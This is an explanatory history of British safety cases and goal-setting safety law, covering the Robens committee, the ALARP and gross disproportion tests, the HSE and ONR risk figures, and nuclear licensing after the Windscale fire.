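# Origins of safety cases in nuclear, offshore, rail and defence regulation

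## What is a safety case, and what kind of law did it grow out of?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that runs the system, such as an oil platform or a reactor, writes the case, and an outside body, usually a government regulator, examines it. British law came to require safety cases for nuclear sites, major chemical plants, offshore oil and gas installations and, for a time, railways. The Ministry of Defence asks for them when it buys equipment. Other countries and industries have adopted, altered or rejected the idea. Some AI researchers and developers have also used it to argue that a model is safe enough to deploy.

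Histories of the safety case usually begin with accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links it to the fire at the Windscale reactor, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant and the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform. Such accidents explain when governments acted better than they explain why Britain asked companies to argue that their operations were safe instead of giving them more rules. That choice came largely from a change in thinking about the purpose of safety law, which a committee led by Lord Robens set out in 1972.

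### Claim, argument and evidence

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines a safety case as an argument, clear enough to follow and strong enough to withstand challenge, that running a system in a given context is acceptably safe. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can show absolute safety. The context matters because almost anything can be dangerous if used wrongly, even a house brick, to use Kelly's example. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page gives a similar definition, but also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

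In *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) divided a safety case into a claim about some property of the system, evidence for that claim, and an argument explaining why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim.

An invented example shows why the argument is needed. A workshop keeps compressed air in a steel tank fitted with a relief valve, which opens automatically when the pressure gets too high. The owner claims that the tank will not burst in ordinary use in that workshop. The evidence is a certificate that the tank held 15 bar on test, the valve's setting of 10 bar, a calculation that the open valve lets air out faster than the compressor can pump it in, and a yearly measurement of the wall's thickness. None of these alone shows that the tank is safe. The argument is that a tank bursts only if the pressure rises beyond what a sound wall can bear,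 or if the wall becomes too weak to bear the usual pressure. The valve prevents the excess pressure, and the yearly measurement detects rust before it weakens the wall that much.

Writing out the reasoning this way exposes the assumption that the valve will open when it should. The owner can turn that assumption into a smaller claim with its own evidence. If the switch that stops the compressor fails about once in ten years, and one valve in a hundred sticks shut when needed, pressure would rise unchecked about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year), provided the two failures are independent. If the same careless fitter maintains both parts, the failures are not independent and the true rate is higher. The case also depends on the equipment around the tank. With a bigger compressor, the valve may no longer release pressure fast enough, and the case would then fail even though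 the tank is unchanged.

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic arguments, which work like proofs, from probabilistic ones, which combine failure rates, and qualitative ones, which rest on things like compliance with a recognised standard. They expect most real cases to mix these. They also reworked an existing safety case for a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel to fit their scheme. The argument is that good manufacture and inspection keep cracks rare and find most of those that form. If a crack does grow, it leaks, and detectors pick up the water and shut the reactor down. A sudden rupture with no leak beforehand is treated as "incredible", based on extensive research into how metals fracture. A separate argument uses the record of similar vessels, so that one mistake need not invalidate the whole case. The case still depends heavily on the claim that a vessel always leaks before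 it breaks, and setting it out in this form lets a sceptical reader see which claims to challenge.

In practice, writers neglect the argument. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases and talked to the people who accept them, complained of hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it) with almost no explanation of how they bore on safety. Kelly pointed out that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. Official guidance has since addressed this problem, though writers may not follow it. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, includes a worked example built from claim, argument and evidence.

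### Two ways to write a safety law

The duty holder is the organisation that creates or controls a risk and is legally responsible for managing it. Legislators can tell a duty holder either what to do or what to achieve. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) illustrates the difference with two British rules from the 1960s.

Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment, design or procedure. For example, 1965 regulations on power presses, the machines that stamp and cut metal, required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a press after its tools were set and before anyone used it. Goal-setting regulation states the outcome and leaves the means to the duty holder. The Factories Act 1961 required that every dangerous part of machinery be "securely fenced", but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what a fence should look like. This approach was already decades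 old, since the 1961 wording restated law from the early 1900s.

People widely credited the prescriptive power press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research needed to establish the cause, and suspects that the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors enforcing them.

Goal-setting law can be strict, though it is easily mistaken for lenient law. In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, distinguished how strict a duty is from how detailed it is. The fencing duty was strict but not detailed, although the courts later narrowed it by reading "dangerous" to mean foreseeably dangerous. Cullen also noticed that a law can prescribe a process without prescribing an outcome. The duty to write a safety case is an example. Legislators specify in some detail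 that the operator must identify its hazards, assess the risks and justify its precautions, but not what the precautions must be.

In a permissioning regime, a hazardous activity may not start or continue until the regulator has licensed it or accepted a safety case for it. British nuclear operators need a licence. Under regulations of 1992, offshore operators needed formal acceptance of their safety case and could then be prosecuted for not following the procedures in it. The rules for chemical manufacturers, under regulations of 1984, were looser. Manufacturers submitted a safety report, which the regulator did not formally accept but could keep sending back for improvement. Cullen stressed that controls like these are very much the exception. Most British employers have legal duties, but nobody checks their reasoning in advance.

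### The Robens committee and the 1974 Act

Those general duties come from the Robens committee, which Barbara Castle, the Labour employment minister, appointed in May 1970. Wilkinson stresses that this was a planned review, not a response to a disaster. *Accidents and Apathy*, a history by Sirrs that draws on the committee's own papers, shows that the review was prompted by workplace casualties and a deadlock over reform. Work was killing about 1,000 people a year and injuring half a million. Reported factory accidents had jumped by almost a third in 1964, though partly because of better reporting. Ministers had tried and failed since 1967 to agree a revision of the Factories Act with unions and employers, and wanted a way out.

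Disaster did play some part in this history. Alfred Robens was chairman of the National Coal Board in 1966, when a tip of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, and his appointment to chair the committee has been criticised ever since. The committee itself used Aberfan as an example of what was wrong with British lawmaking, because Parliament had responded with a statute specifically about tips.

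According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee complained that Parliament had spent more than a century passing laws in response to individual scandals, which had produced nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced them in England. New factory regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen, while industry changed much faster. Sirrs adds that about 8 million workers, almost a third of the total, had no statutory protection.

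The committee's deeper objection was that the rules dealt with guards, ventilation and lighting, and hardly at all with training, supervision or the way a firm organised its work. Five in six of the accidents that factories reported had happened without anyone breaking a specific rule, so on that figure even perfect compliance would not have prevented most of them. The figure does not show that better-chosen rules would also have failed, which is roughly what the unions argued. Worse, in the committee's view, so much detailed law led people to think of safety as the inspector's job. The committee called the resulting "apathy" the most important single reason for accidents at work, and concluded that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system".

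Its main proposals were therefore that one Act should set out the basic responsibilities of everyone at work, and that regulations should be fewer, simpler and replaced by codes of practice wherever possible. Employers should write down their safety policies and consult their workers. Inspectors should spend less time on routine visits and more on serious problems, and should have new powers to issue notices ordering a firm to improve or to stop. On the day of publication, the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the Commons that the committee also wanted a single national authority to run the whole system (Hansard, 1972).

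Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that lets an employer weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Section 3 extends a similar duty to people who are not employees, including the public. According to Cullen, the drafters modelled these duties on the common law of negligence but made a breach a crime, and an accused employer must show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Flixborough explosion of 1 June 1974 is unlikely to have had a large influence on section 3, though a history project at the University of Reading partly attributes the section to it. Robens had already recommended protection for the public, and Sirrs records that the Act differed only in minor ways from a bill of January 1974.

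The single authority became two bodies because several departments resisted giving up their inspectors, and officials worried about putting inspectors under a board that included employers and unions. A Health and Safety Commission, which included both groups, made policy, while a Health and Safety Executive staffed by civil servants enforced the law. The two merged in 2008.

### Did Robens trust employers too much?

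Some people thought so from the start. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, made the fullest contemporary attack in Parliament in a debate in May 1973 (Hansard, 1973). He accepted that industry was apathetic about safety but denied that the law had caused this. Apathy cost employers little, since the average fine under the Factories Acts in 1970 was £40, and in 1971 inspectors brought 1,330 prosecutions while 268,000 accidents were reported. With about 1,000 inspectors for 1¼ million workplaces, he argued, Britain in effect already had self-regulation, and the accident figures were its result. He quoted a trade union solicitor, W. H. Thompson, who called self-regulation a euphemism for "no regulation at all".

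The Robens report held management at least as responsible as workers for injuries and told employers to look first to their own attitudes, so the criticism that it blamed workers for their own injuries is wrong. The charge of misplaced trust is harder to dismiss. Sirrs found that the committee accepted, without testing it, the factory inspectorate's belief that more prosecution would do little good, and quickly set aside the unions' case for more inspectors and higher fines. Evidence available at the time also suggested that the threat of compulsion could work. Years of exhortation had produced few joint safety committees, but their number rose by 69 per cent between 1966 and 1969, once a minister had threatened to make them compulsory.

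The Robens committee's answer was that inspectors could concentrate on the serious problems if industry handled more of its own. "We are not advocating a slacker approach," it wrote. In 1979 a later body of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, gave the idea a better name, "supervised self-regulation", in which the operator works out its own precautions and the regulator challenges them. For refineries and oil platforms this is a fair reply to Kinnock, because such sites are few and a competent regulator can read their safety cases. It does much less for ordinary factories and building sites, where the problem is the shortage of inspectors that Kinnock described. The dispute continues. In a *Work and Health* review of a book subtitled "50 Years of Regulatory Failure", Brodie (2025) notes that the 1974 Act remains Britain's principal safety statute and commends the book's account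 of the system's "stark deficiencies".

### From general duties to safety cases

Wilkinson sees a direct line from the Robens principles to the safety reports that chemical plant operators had to write from 1984. Once the law leaves employers to work out their own precautions, someone will want to check that they have done so, and at a plant where an accident could kill hundreds of people, that check needs to come before an accident. But nuclear operators needed licences well before Robens reported, so the committee cannot have invented the practice of making operators justify themselves in advance. The committee supplied the general theory under which that practice spread to other industries.

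| What happened | Law or inquiry that came after |
|---|---|
| Windscale reactor fire, 1957 | Nuclear site licensing, 1959; Nuclear Installations Act 1965 |
| No disaster: the Robens review, 1970–72 | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 |
| Flixborough explosion, 1974 (28 dead); toxic release at Seveso, Italy, 1976 | European "Seveso" directive, 1982; British chemical-site regulations, 1984 and 1999 |
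| Piper Alpha platform fire, 1988 (167 dead) | Offshore safety case regulations, 1992 |
| Clapham Junction rail crash, 1988 (35 dead) | Railway safety case regulations, 1994 |
| Loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, 2006 (14 dead) | Inquiry report condemning the aircraft's safety case, 2009 |

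## How far does British law require risks to be reduced?

The 1974 Act does not define "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), the phrase that limits an employer's duties. Engineers and inspectors more often talk about reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same tests to both, although a prosecutor must use the statute's wording. Those tests come mainly from a lawsuit over a death in a Welsh coal mine.

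### The Edwards case

In November 1947 Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of the side wall fell and killed him. According to the encyclopaedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the wall was very hard fireclay, unsupported by timber or lining. It gave way at a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that binds poorly to the material next to it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless he could prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable, as the legal advice charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

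The National Coal Board lost in the Court of Appeal in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

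The law leans towards safety, though it does not require every precaution that is physically possible. An owner must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. An owner who leaves one out must prove that the cost was too high to justify it, because an injured worker or an inspector usually knows much less about what it would cost. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on an employer accused of a crime. The prosecutor need not show that anyone came to harm, because the Court of Appeal held in a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger.

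### Two attacks on the test

The European Commission thought that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave employers too generous a defence, and argued that it was incompatible with the 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), on 14 June 2007. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, welcomed the result in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007).

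The victory was narrower than that title suggests. The barrister Brent McDonald (2007) reported in *Being reasonable* that the Commission lost because it had not argued its case clearly enough or backed it with evidence. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, agreed that the case should fail but thought that an employer's defence should rest on technical feasibility alone. That would have removed money from Asquith's scale, but British regulators still count it.

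ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, made a more practical complaint about a case in which workers had not followed their instructions. Without asking why, the court accepted that the employer could not have foreseen what those particular workers would do, and had therefore done all that was reasonably practicable. If courts reason like that, the employer's burden of proof is easier to meet than the wording of the law suggests.

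British judges have disagreed about the word "gross". The House of Lords left it out in a similar mining case, *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), as a contributor to a safety practitioners' forum pointed out in the discussion *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*. In *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope said that the 1974 Act was not meant to put wholly unreasonable burdens on employers, and that it dealt with "material" risks which any reasonable person would recognise. But the Law Lords gave no guidance on what is reasonably practicable, which the safety magazine SHP regretted in *Legislation and proportionality*.

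In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about deafness among factory workers, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a former division of HSE, still apply the gross disproportion test.

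### What the duty comes to in money

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. In less obvious cases, a company may need to calculate whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of an invented chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the likelihood of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The chance of an explosion in the plant's lifetime is therefore about 25 × 0.00001 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Eliminating the risk would avert, on average, 20 × 0.00025 = 0.005 deaths. HSE valued the prevention of one death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so averting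 0.005 deaths is worth £6,684. HSE calculates the benefit of preventing the injuries in the same way.

| Harm from the explosion | People | Value of preventing each case | Value × people × 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

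If the company only had to break even, it could stop spending at £9,283. To allow for "gross", HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. It thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The word "gross", which Lord Mance objected to, could therefore add more than £80,000 to what the company has to spend.

No court has fixed the factor by which the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before the measure can be rejected. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, still cites these figures.

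The limit is only £93,000, for an explosion that could kill 20 people, because the explosion is so unlikely. The figure is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of that likelihood, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A safety measure costing £150,000 fails the test as calculated, but if the explosion is really three times as likely, the limit rises to about £280,000 and the company has to pay for the measure. HSE would not accept the original calculation as a compelling reason to refuse.

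HSE also limits what a company may count as a cost. The company may include installation, training, maintenance and any production it actually loses. An offshore operator may not count the full value of oil that stays in the field during the work, since it can sell that oil later. HSE holds rich and poor firms to the same standard, so a company may not argue that it cannot afford a measure. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and reduces risk nearly as much.

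HSE says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with relevant good practice, rather than by such a calculation. Relevant good practice means the controls and standards that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law. A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from it unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. Relying on good practice works well for common hazards, where other people have already weighed the costs, but less well for large or unusual plants, where it may not cover all the risks. These plants are often the ones that need safety cases.

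### How much risk is too much?

Asquith's test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, but sets no upper limit on the risk itself. A very dangerous plant could therefore pass if every way of making it safer were extremely expensive.

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the framework to every industry.

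The framework uses individual risk, the yearly probability that a hazard kills a person exposed to it. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for either. Between these limits it is tolerable, provided it is ALARP. ONR compares the top of the scale with risks too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing, and the bottom with crossing the road or taking a train. Someone who would certainly die in the chemical plant explosion faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the tolerable region.

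Measures of individual risk do not show how many people a single accident could kill. HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, and it wants companies to take this into account when they judge what is grossly disproportionate. ONR has separate figures for nuclear accidents that would kill 100 people or more. It considers a frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year unacceptable, and it does not press for further reductions below 1 in 10 million a year.

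These boundaries are regulators' policy, whereas the ALARP duty is law. A company may therefore have done everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant that the regulator wants to shut. Conversely, a company that skips a cheap and easy precaution breaks the law even if the risk is below 1 in a million, although inspectors will not normally pursue the breach.

### Where the nuclear dose figure came from

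ONR turned the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a basic safety level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a basic safety objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. Some of the targets are radiation doses, so ONR had to convert probabilities of death into doses.

It used the linear no-threshold model, the international standard, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The conversion rate is a 5 per cent chance of eventual death from cancer per sievert, the unit of dose. The yearly dose that matches a risk of 1 in a million is therefore

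0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts (mSv).

ONR set this figure as its objective for the dose that anyone outside a nuclear site receives in normal operation. One transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times that dose.

| Yearly dose | What it is | Yearly risk at 5% per sievert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | Legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | UK average, almost all natural and medical | about 1 in 7,400 |
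| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public; ONR's objective for radiation workers | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's objective for people off the site | 1 in a million |

On these figures, the average person's ordinary exposure carries more risk than the framework would let a company impose on its neighbours. The model may exaggerate the danger of small doses, as some critics argue, or people may only be applying a reasonably stricter standard to companies than to natural radiation, such as that from Cornwall's granite. The table also shows that ONR did not apply the 1-in-a-million standard evenly, since its objective for radiation workers is 50 times the figure for the public.

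### Has ALARP become a ratchet?

In 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which by then was suspected of adding to the high cost of British reactors. Fingleton concluded that ALARP sometimes pushes risk ever lower for negligible benefit. Designers treat the safety objectives as targets. When a new plant does better than the old ones, its performance becomes relevant good practice, and inspectors measure the next plant against it.

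The best evidence for this is that the regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. It acknowledged that its estimates of the risk had not changed much.

Fingleton's case studies are less conclusive, partly because he does not reference the evidence behind them. Two concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE put forward for British approval. Some inspectors wanted it to meet a 30 cm lifting limit taken from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design, and one suggested remedy was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after time spent arguing. The designers also added expensive ventilation filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton presents this as a company giving in when it should have pushed back. The Atomic Weapons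 Establishment did push back, over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months. That suggests the law already leaves room for proportionate decisions, and that timid companies are as much of a problem as demanding inspectors. Fingleton blames both, and writes that the dose targets have "substantial cost implications", but he does not quantify them.

Defenders of the system reply, correctly on paper, that the objectives bind nobody and that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for more. But designers who treat the objectives as targets have support in ONR's own guide, whose October 2025 edition says that achieving them "should be an aim for new facilities" where reasonably practicable.

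Fingleton wanted ministers to define tolerable nuclear risk themselves. They would then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. Under that direction, an easy precaution against a very small risk would usually no longer be compulsory. He also wanted the law to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. The Nuclear Institute, the industry's professional body, welcomed the review's promise of savings in its *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce report*. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers were more guarded, and their *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* identifies a tension between direction by ministers and the regulator's independence.

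### What has changed since the review

In a UK government steer published in November 2025, the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, told regulators and companies to treat time as a risk in its own right. He said that where a further precaution offers only marginal benefit, they should record that judgement and move on. Alongside the steer, the government published *Ways of Working*, nine principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry. One principle is that people should have proper routes for getting a second opinion or raising concerns, which addresses the reluctance to push back. The regulator, ONR, endorsed the principles in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

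The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March. The response calls the 0.02 mSv figure "overly conservative" but does not change the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or HSE's general framework. The government was more cautious than Fingleton on gross disproportion. It undertook to define the term in legislation, after consulting employers and unions, without reducing anyone's protection.

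It also wants companies, not regulators, to identify relevant good practice. ONR's October 2025 guide had said that regulators determine what counts, subject to the courts. The guide acknowledged that relevant good practice has no legal force of its own, that "good" does not mean "best", and that a company may do something else if it still meets the ALARP duty. In July 2026 ONR published a draft revision of the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft describes most of these principles as a source of "potential good practice" and allows other approaches that achieve equivalent safety. Inspectors will still decide what is equivalent, so the shift in power to companies may be modest.

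The draft also drops the word "objective" and calls the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek improvements. For people outside the site, it raises this level from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. ONR (2026) justifies the new figure by the doses likely around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured, and what existing and modern plants can achieve, but gives no new estimate of the danger. The regulator's tightening of its figures in 2006 did not follow a change in the science either. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 0.1 mSv a year means an annual risk of 1 in 200,000, five times the 1 in a million that the same draft gives as the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

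The government promised to convene an expert panel to consider whether 1 in a million is still the right boundary for nuclear sites, with findings due by June 2026. On 27 July, ONR was still waiting for the findings, and its draft principles relied on HSE's boundaries from 2001. ONR intends to update the risk framework once it has them. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles.

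## How did the Windscale fire lead to nuclear licensing, and what must a licensee show?

Britain began licensing nuclear sites in 1959, less than two years after a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The fire showed why someone outside the organisation running a reactor should check its safety. But the new law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, including Windscale.

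### The fire and the inquiries

The two Windscale piles made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Each was a huge block of graphite with uranium fuel in channels running through it. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air left through a tall chimney. Radiation knocks the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy in the block. Operators had to let this energy out periodically by warming the core, a routine operation called a Wigner release.

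The crew of Pile No. 1 began heating the reactor's graphite core on 7 October 1957. The next morning most of their instruments showed the graphite cooling, so they heated the core again. Parts of it were still hot, and the second heating probably burst a fuel cartridge, whose uranium caught fire. The fans fed the fire with air, and it had spread through more than a hundred channels by the time workers saw it on 10 October. They pushed out fuel to make a firebreak and tried carbon dioxide. At 8.55 the next morning, according to Hansard (1957), they turned on water, which brought the fire under control. Radioactive iodine had by then settled on the surrounding farms, and the authorities stopped sales of milk from about 200 square miles.

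The Windscale fire could have been much worse without the filters on the chimneys. The physicist Sir John Cockcroft had warned that burning uranium could send radioactive material up the chimney. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) recounts that builders fitted the filters only after the chimneys were up, and that engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". No outside body had the power to require the filters, so the precaution depended on Cockcroft's persistence.

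Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the first inquiry. His committee sat at Windscale for nine days and interviewed 37 people. It submitted its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* to the Authority's own chairman. Penney concluded that the crew had applied the second heating too soon and too fast. But the temperature gauges were placed for normal running, not for a Wigner release, and the crew had no proper manual for the operation. The government published a shortened account in November 1957 and kept the full report secret until 1988.

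Sir Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, then led three committees on the Authority's organisation, its health and safety arrangements, and the technical lessons. The Authority accepted the need for several new senior technical posts, as its chairman's letter in Hansard (1958) shows, and strengthened its safety branch. The technical committee wanted better instruments on Pile No. 2 before anyone attempted another Wigner release, but the Authority never restarted either pile.

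All these changes were inside the Authority. In January 1958 the Labour MP Arthur Palmer asked about an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. The minister, Reginald Maudling, replied that the Authority should study Fleck's safety report first (Hansard, 1958). Two weeks later the government announced licensing and inspection, in answer to a question about reactors run by bodies other than the Authority.

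### Who needed a licence

The generating board was then building several nuclear power stations without any ministerial directions on reactor safety. It had consulted the Authority's safety branch on their design, and a code of practice was still in draft, according to Hansard (1958). There was also one privately owned research reactor, and more were expected. Nobody was sure what a private owner would owe people harmed by an accident, which made insurance a problem too.

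The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 barred anyone from building or running a reactor on a site without a licence from the minister, who could vary the conditions or revoke it. A new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would advise him and check that licensees complied. Licensees became liable for radioactive harm whether or not they had been careless, and had to hold cover of £5 million. People could claim for up to 30 years, because radiation injuries may take that long to appear.

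Maudling did not mention Windscale in his opening speech on the bill (Hansard, 1959). He told MPs several times that a serious accident was very unlikely. The fire probably hastened the Act, though histories of the inspectorate treat it as the cause. Britain would have needed a similar law anyway, because it was about to hand reactors to an electricity board and private firms.

He gave two reasons for the exemptions. One government department licensing another would be contrary to all practice, and licensing the Authority seemed "rather pointless" because its staff knew more about reactors than anyone who might inspect them. The second reason was reasonable in 1959, when there was hardly any expertise elsewhere, but the Authority's own experts had missed the danger before its recent accident. The Authority would not need a licence, but the prime minister would direct it to cooperate with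 the inspectors and follow their code as far as practicable.

The exemptions ended piecemeal over nearly four decades.

| Sites | When they came under licensing |
|---|---|
| Fuel plants, including the works at Windscale | About 1970, on the creation of British Nuclear Fuels |
| Devonport and Rosyth naval dockyards | 1987, when private companies took over their operation |
| Remaining Atomic Energy Authority sites, such as Harwell and Winfrith | 1990 |
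| Atomic weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield | 1 July 1997 |
| Reactors in naval submarines | Still exempt; a defence regulator oversees them |

Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* gives most of this chronology, and its *Harwell to end well* gives the 1990 date. The dates follow changes in who ran a site more closely than changes in how dangerous it was. Ministers maintained that the exempt bodies applied the same standards as licensees (e.g. Hansard, 1975). That may have been true, but no independent inspector could enforce those standards. A defence minister later told MPs that licensing the weapons factories would provide "independent assurance" of their safety (Hansard, 1997).

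### The licence conditions

Parliament brought the law together in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which still governs licensing. It allows the regulator to attach conditions to a licence, and breaking one is a crime. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, attaches the same 36 conditions to every licence. They cover subjects such as marking the site boundary, training staff and planning for emergencies. Most require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something but let the licensee decide what those arrangements should be.

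An invented example shows how the main ones fit together. A licensee wants to replace the pumps that cool a reactor after it shuts down. The old pumps reach full flow in 10 seconds, but the new ones take 30.

Condition 14, on safety documentation, requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases from design through to decommissioning. The licensee therefore already has a procedure for deciding who writes the argument for the new pumps and who checks it. Condition 22 requires the licensee to classify each modification to existing plant by its importance to safety, because a mistake with cooling pumps could do far more harm than one with a storeroom door. The most important changes may need the regulator's agreement. Conditions 19 to 21 apply similar controls to construction, design changes during construction, and commissioning.

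Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must also use the case to identify the limits within which the operation is safe, which the condition calls operating rules. If the analysis shows that the fuel can survive the extra 20 seconds only if the reactor has been running at or below 95 per cent of full power, that limit becomes an operating rule. Condition 24 requires written instructions that tell control room staff how to stay within the rule. The Windscale crew had no such limits or instructions for their second heating.

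Finally, condition 15 requires periodic review. Years later, the licensee must check whether worn pumps still start in 30 seconds and whether new findings about the fuel mean 95 per cent is too high.

In the 1990s privatised electricity companies were cutting staff and hiring contractors, even for safety work. The inspectorate added condition 36, the newest of the 36 licence conditions, to control such organisational changes. In 1999 John Cowley, a deputy chief inspector, asked whether a licensee's staff still knew enough "to understand and own the safety case".

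### From safety report to safety case

The early licensing debates were about licences, conditions and codes of practice. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the practice of submitting a full safety argument before construction grew out of a dispute at Hartlepool in the early 1970s. Inspectors stopped work on the new reactors because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign and modifications took nearly 18 months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board a great deal. The board did not want inspectors to demand changes so late again, which led to a preliminary safety report that they could examine before construction began.

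"Safety report" was then the usual name. In June 1989 an energy minister told Parliament, without explaining the phrase, that inspectors would consider the choice of a software standard "as part of the safety case" (Hansard, 1989). The term was therefore familiar in the nuclear industry by the end of the 1980s, though the change is hard to date. The older name is still used in the titles of individual documents, such as the pre-construction safety report.

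### What a modern case contains

A nuclear safety case changes over the plant's life. At the design stage it is mostly a statement of intentions and principles, according to ONR's guide *Safety cases*. Before construction starts, it must give confidence that the buildings will do their job and that the layout will not prevent safe operation, because thick concrete is hard to move once it is in place. By the time the plant operates, the arguments and evidence must be complete. Even the earliest version must outline how to dismantle the plant.

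The core of the case is fault analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong, from a jammed valve to an earthquake, and work out how likely each fault is and what would follow. The faults that the plant must withstand make up its design basis. The inspectorate has usually included equipment failures expected more often than about once in 100,000 years, and natural events as severe as one expected every 10,000 years. Engineers analyse these faults using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that one of the protective devices is already out of service. A separate probabilistic analysis uses more realistic assumptions, includes rarer accidents, and adds up the risk for comparison with ONR's figures.

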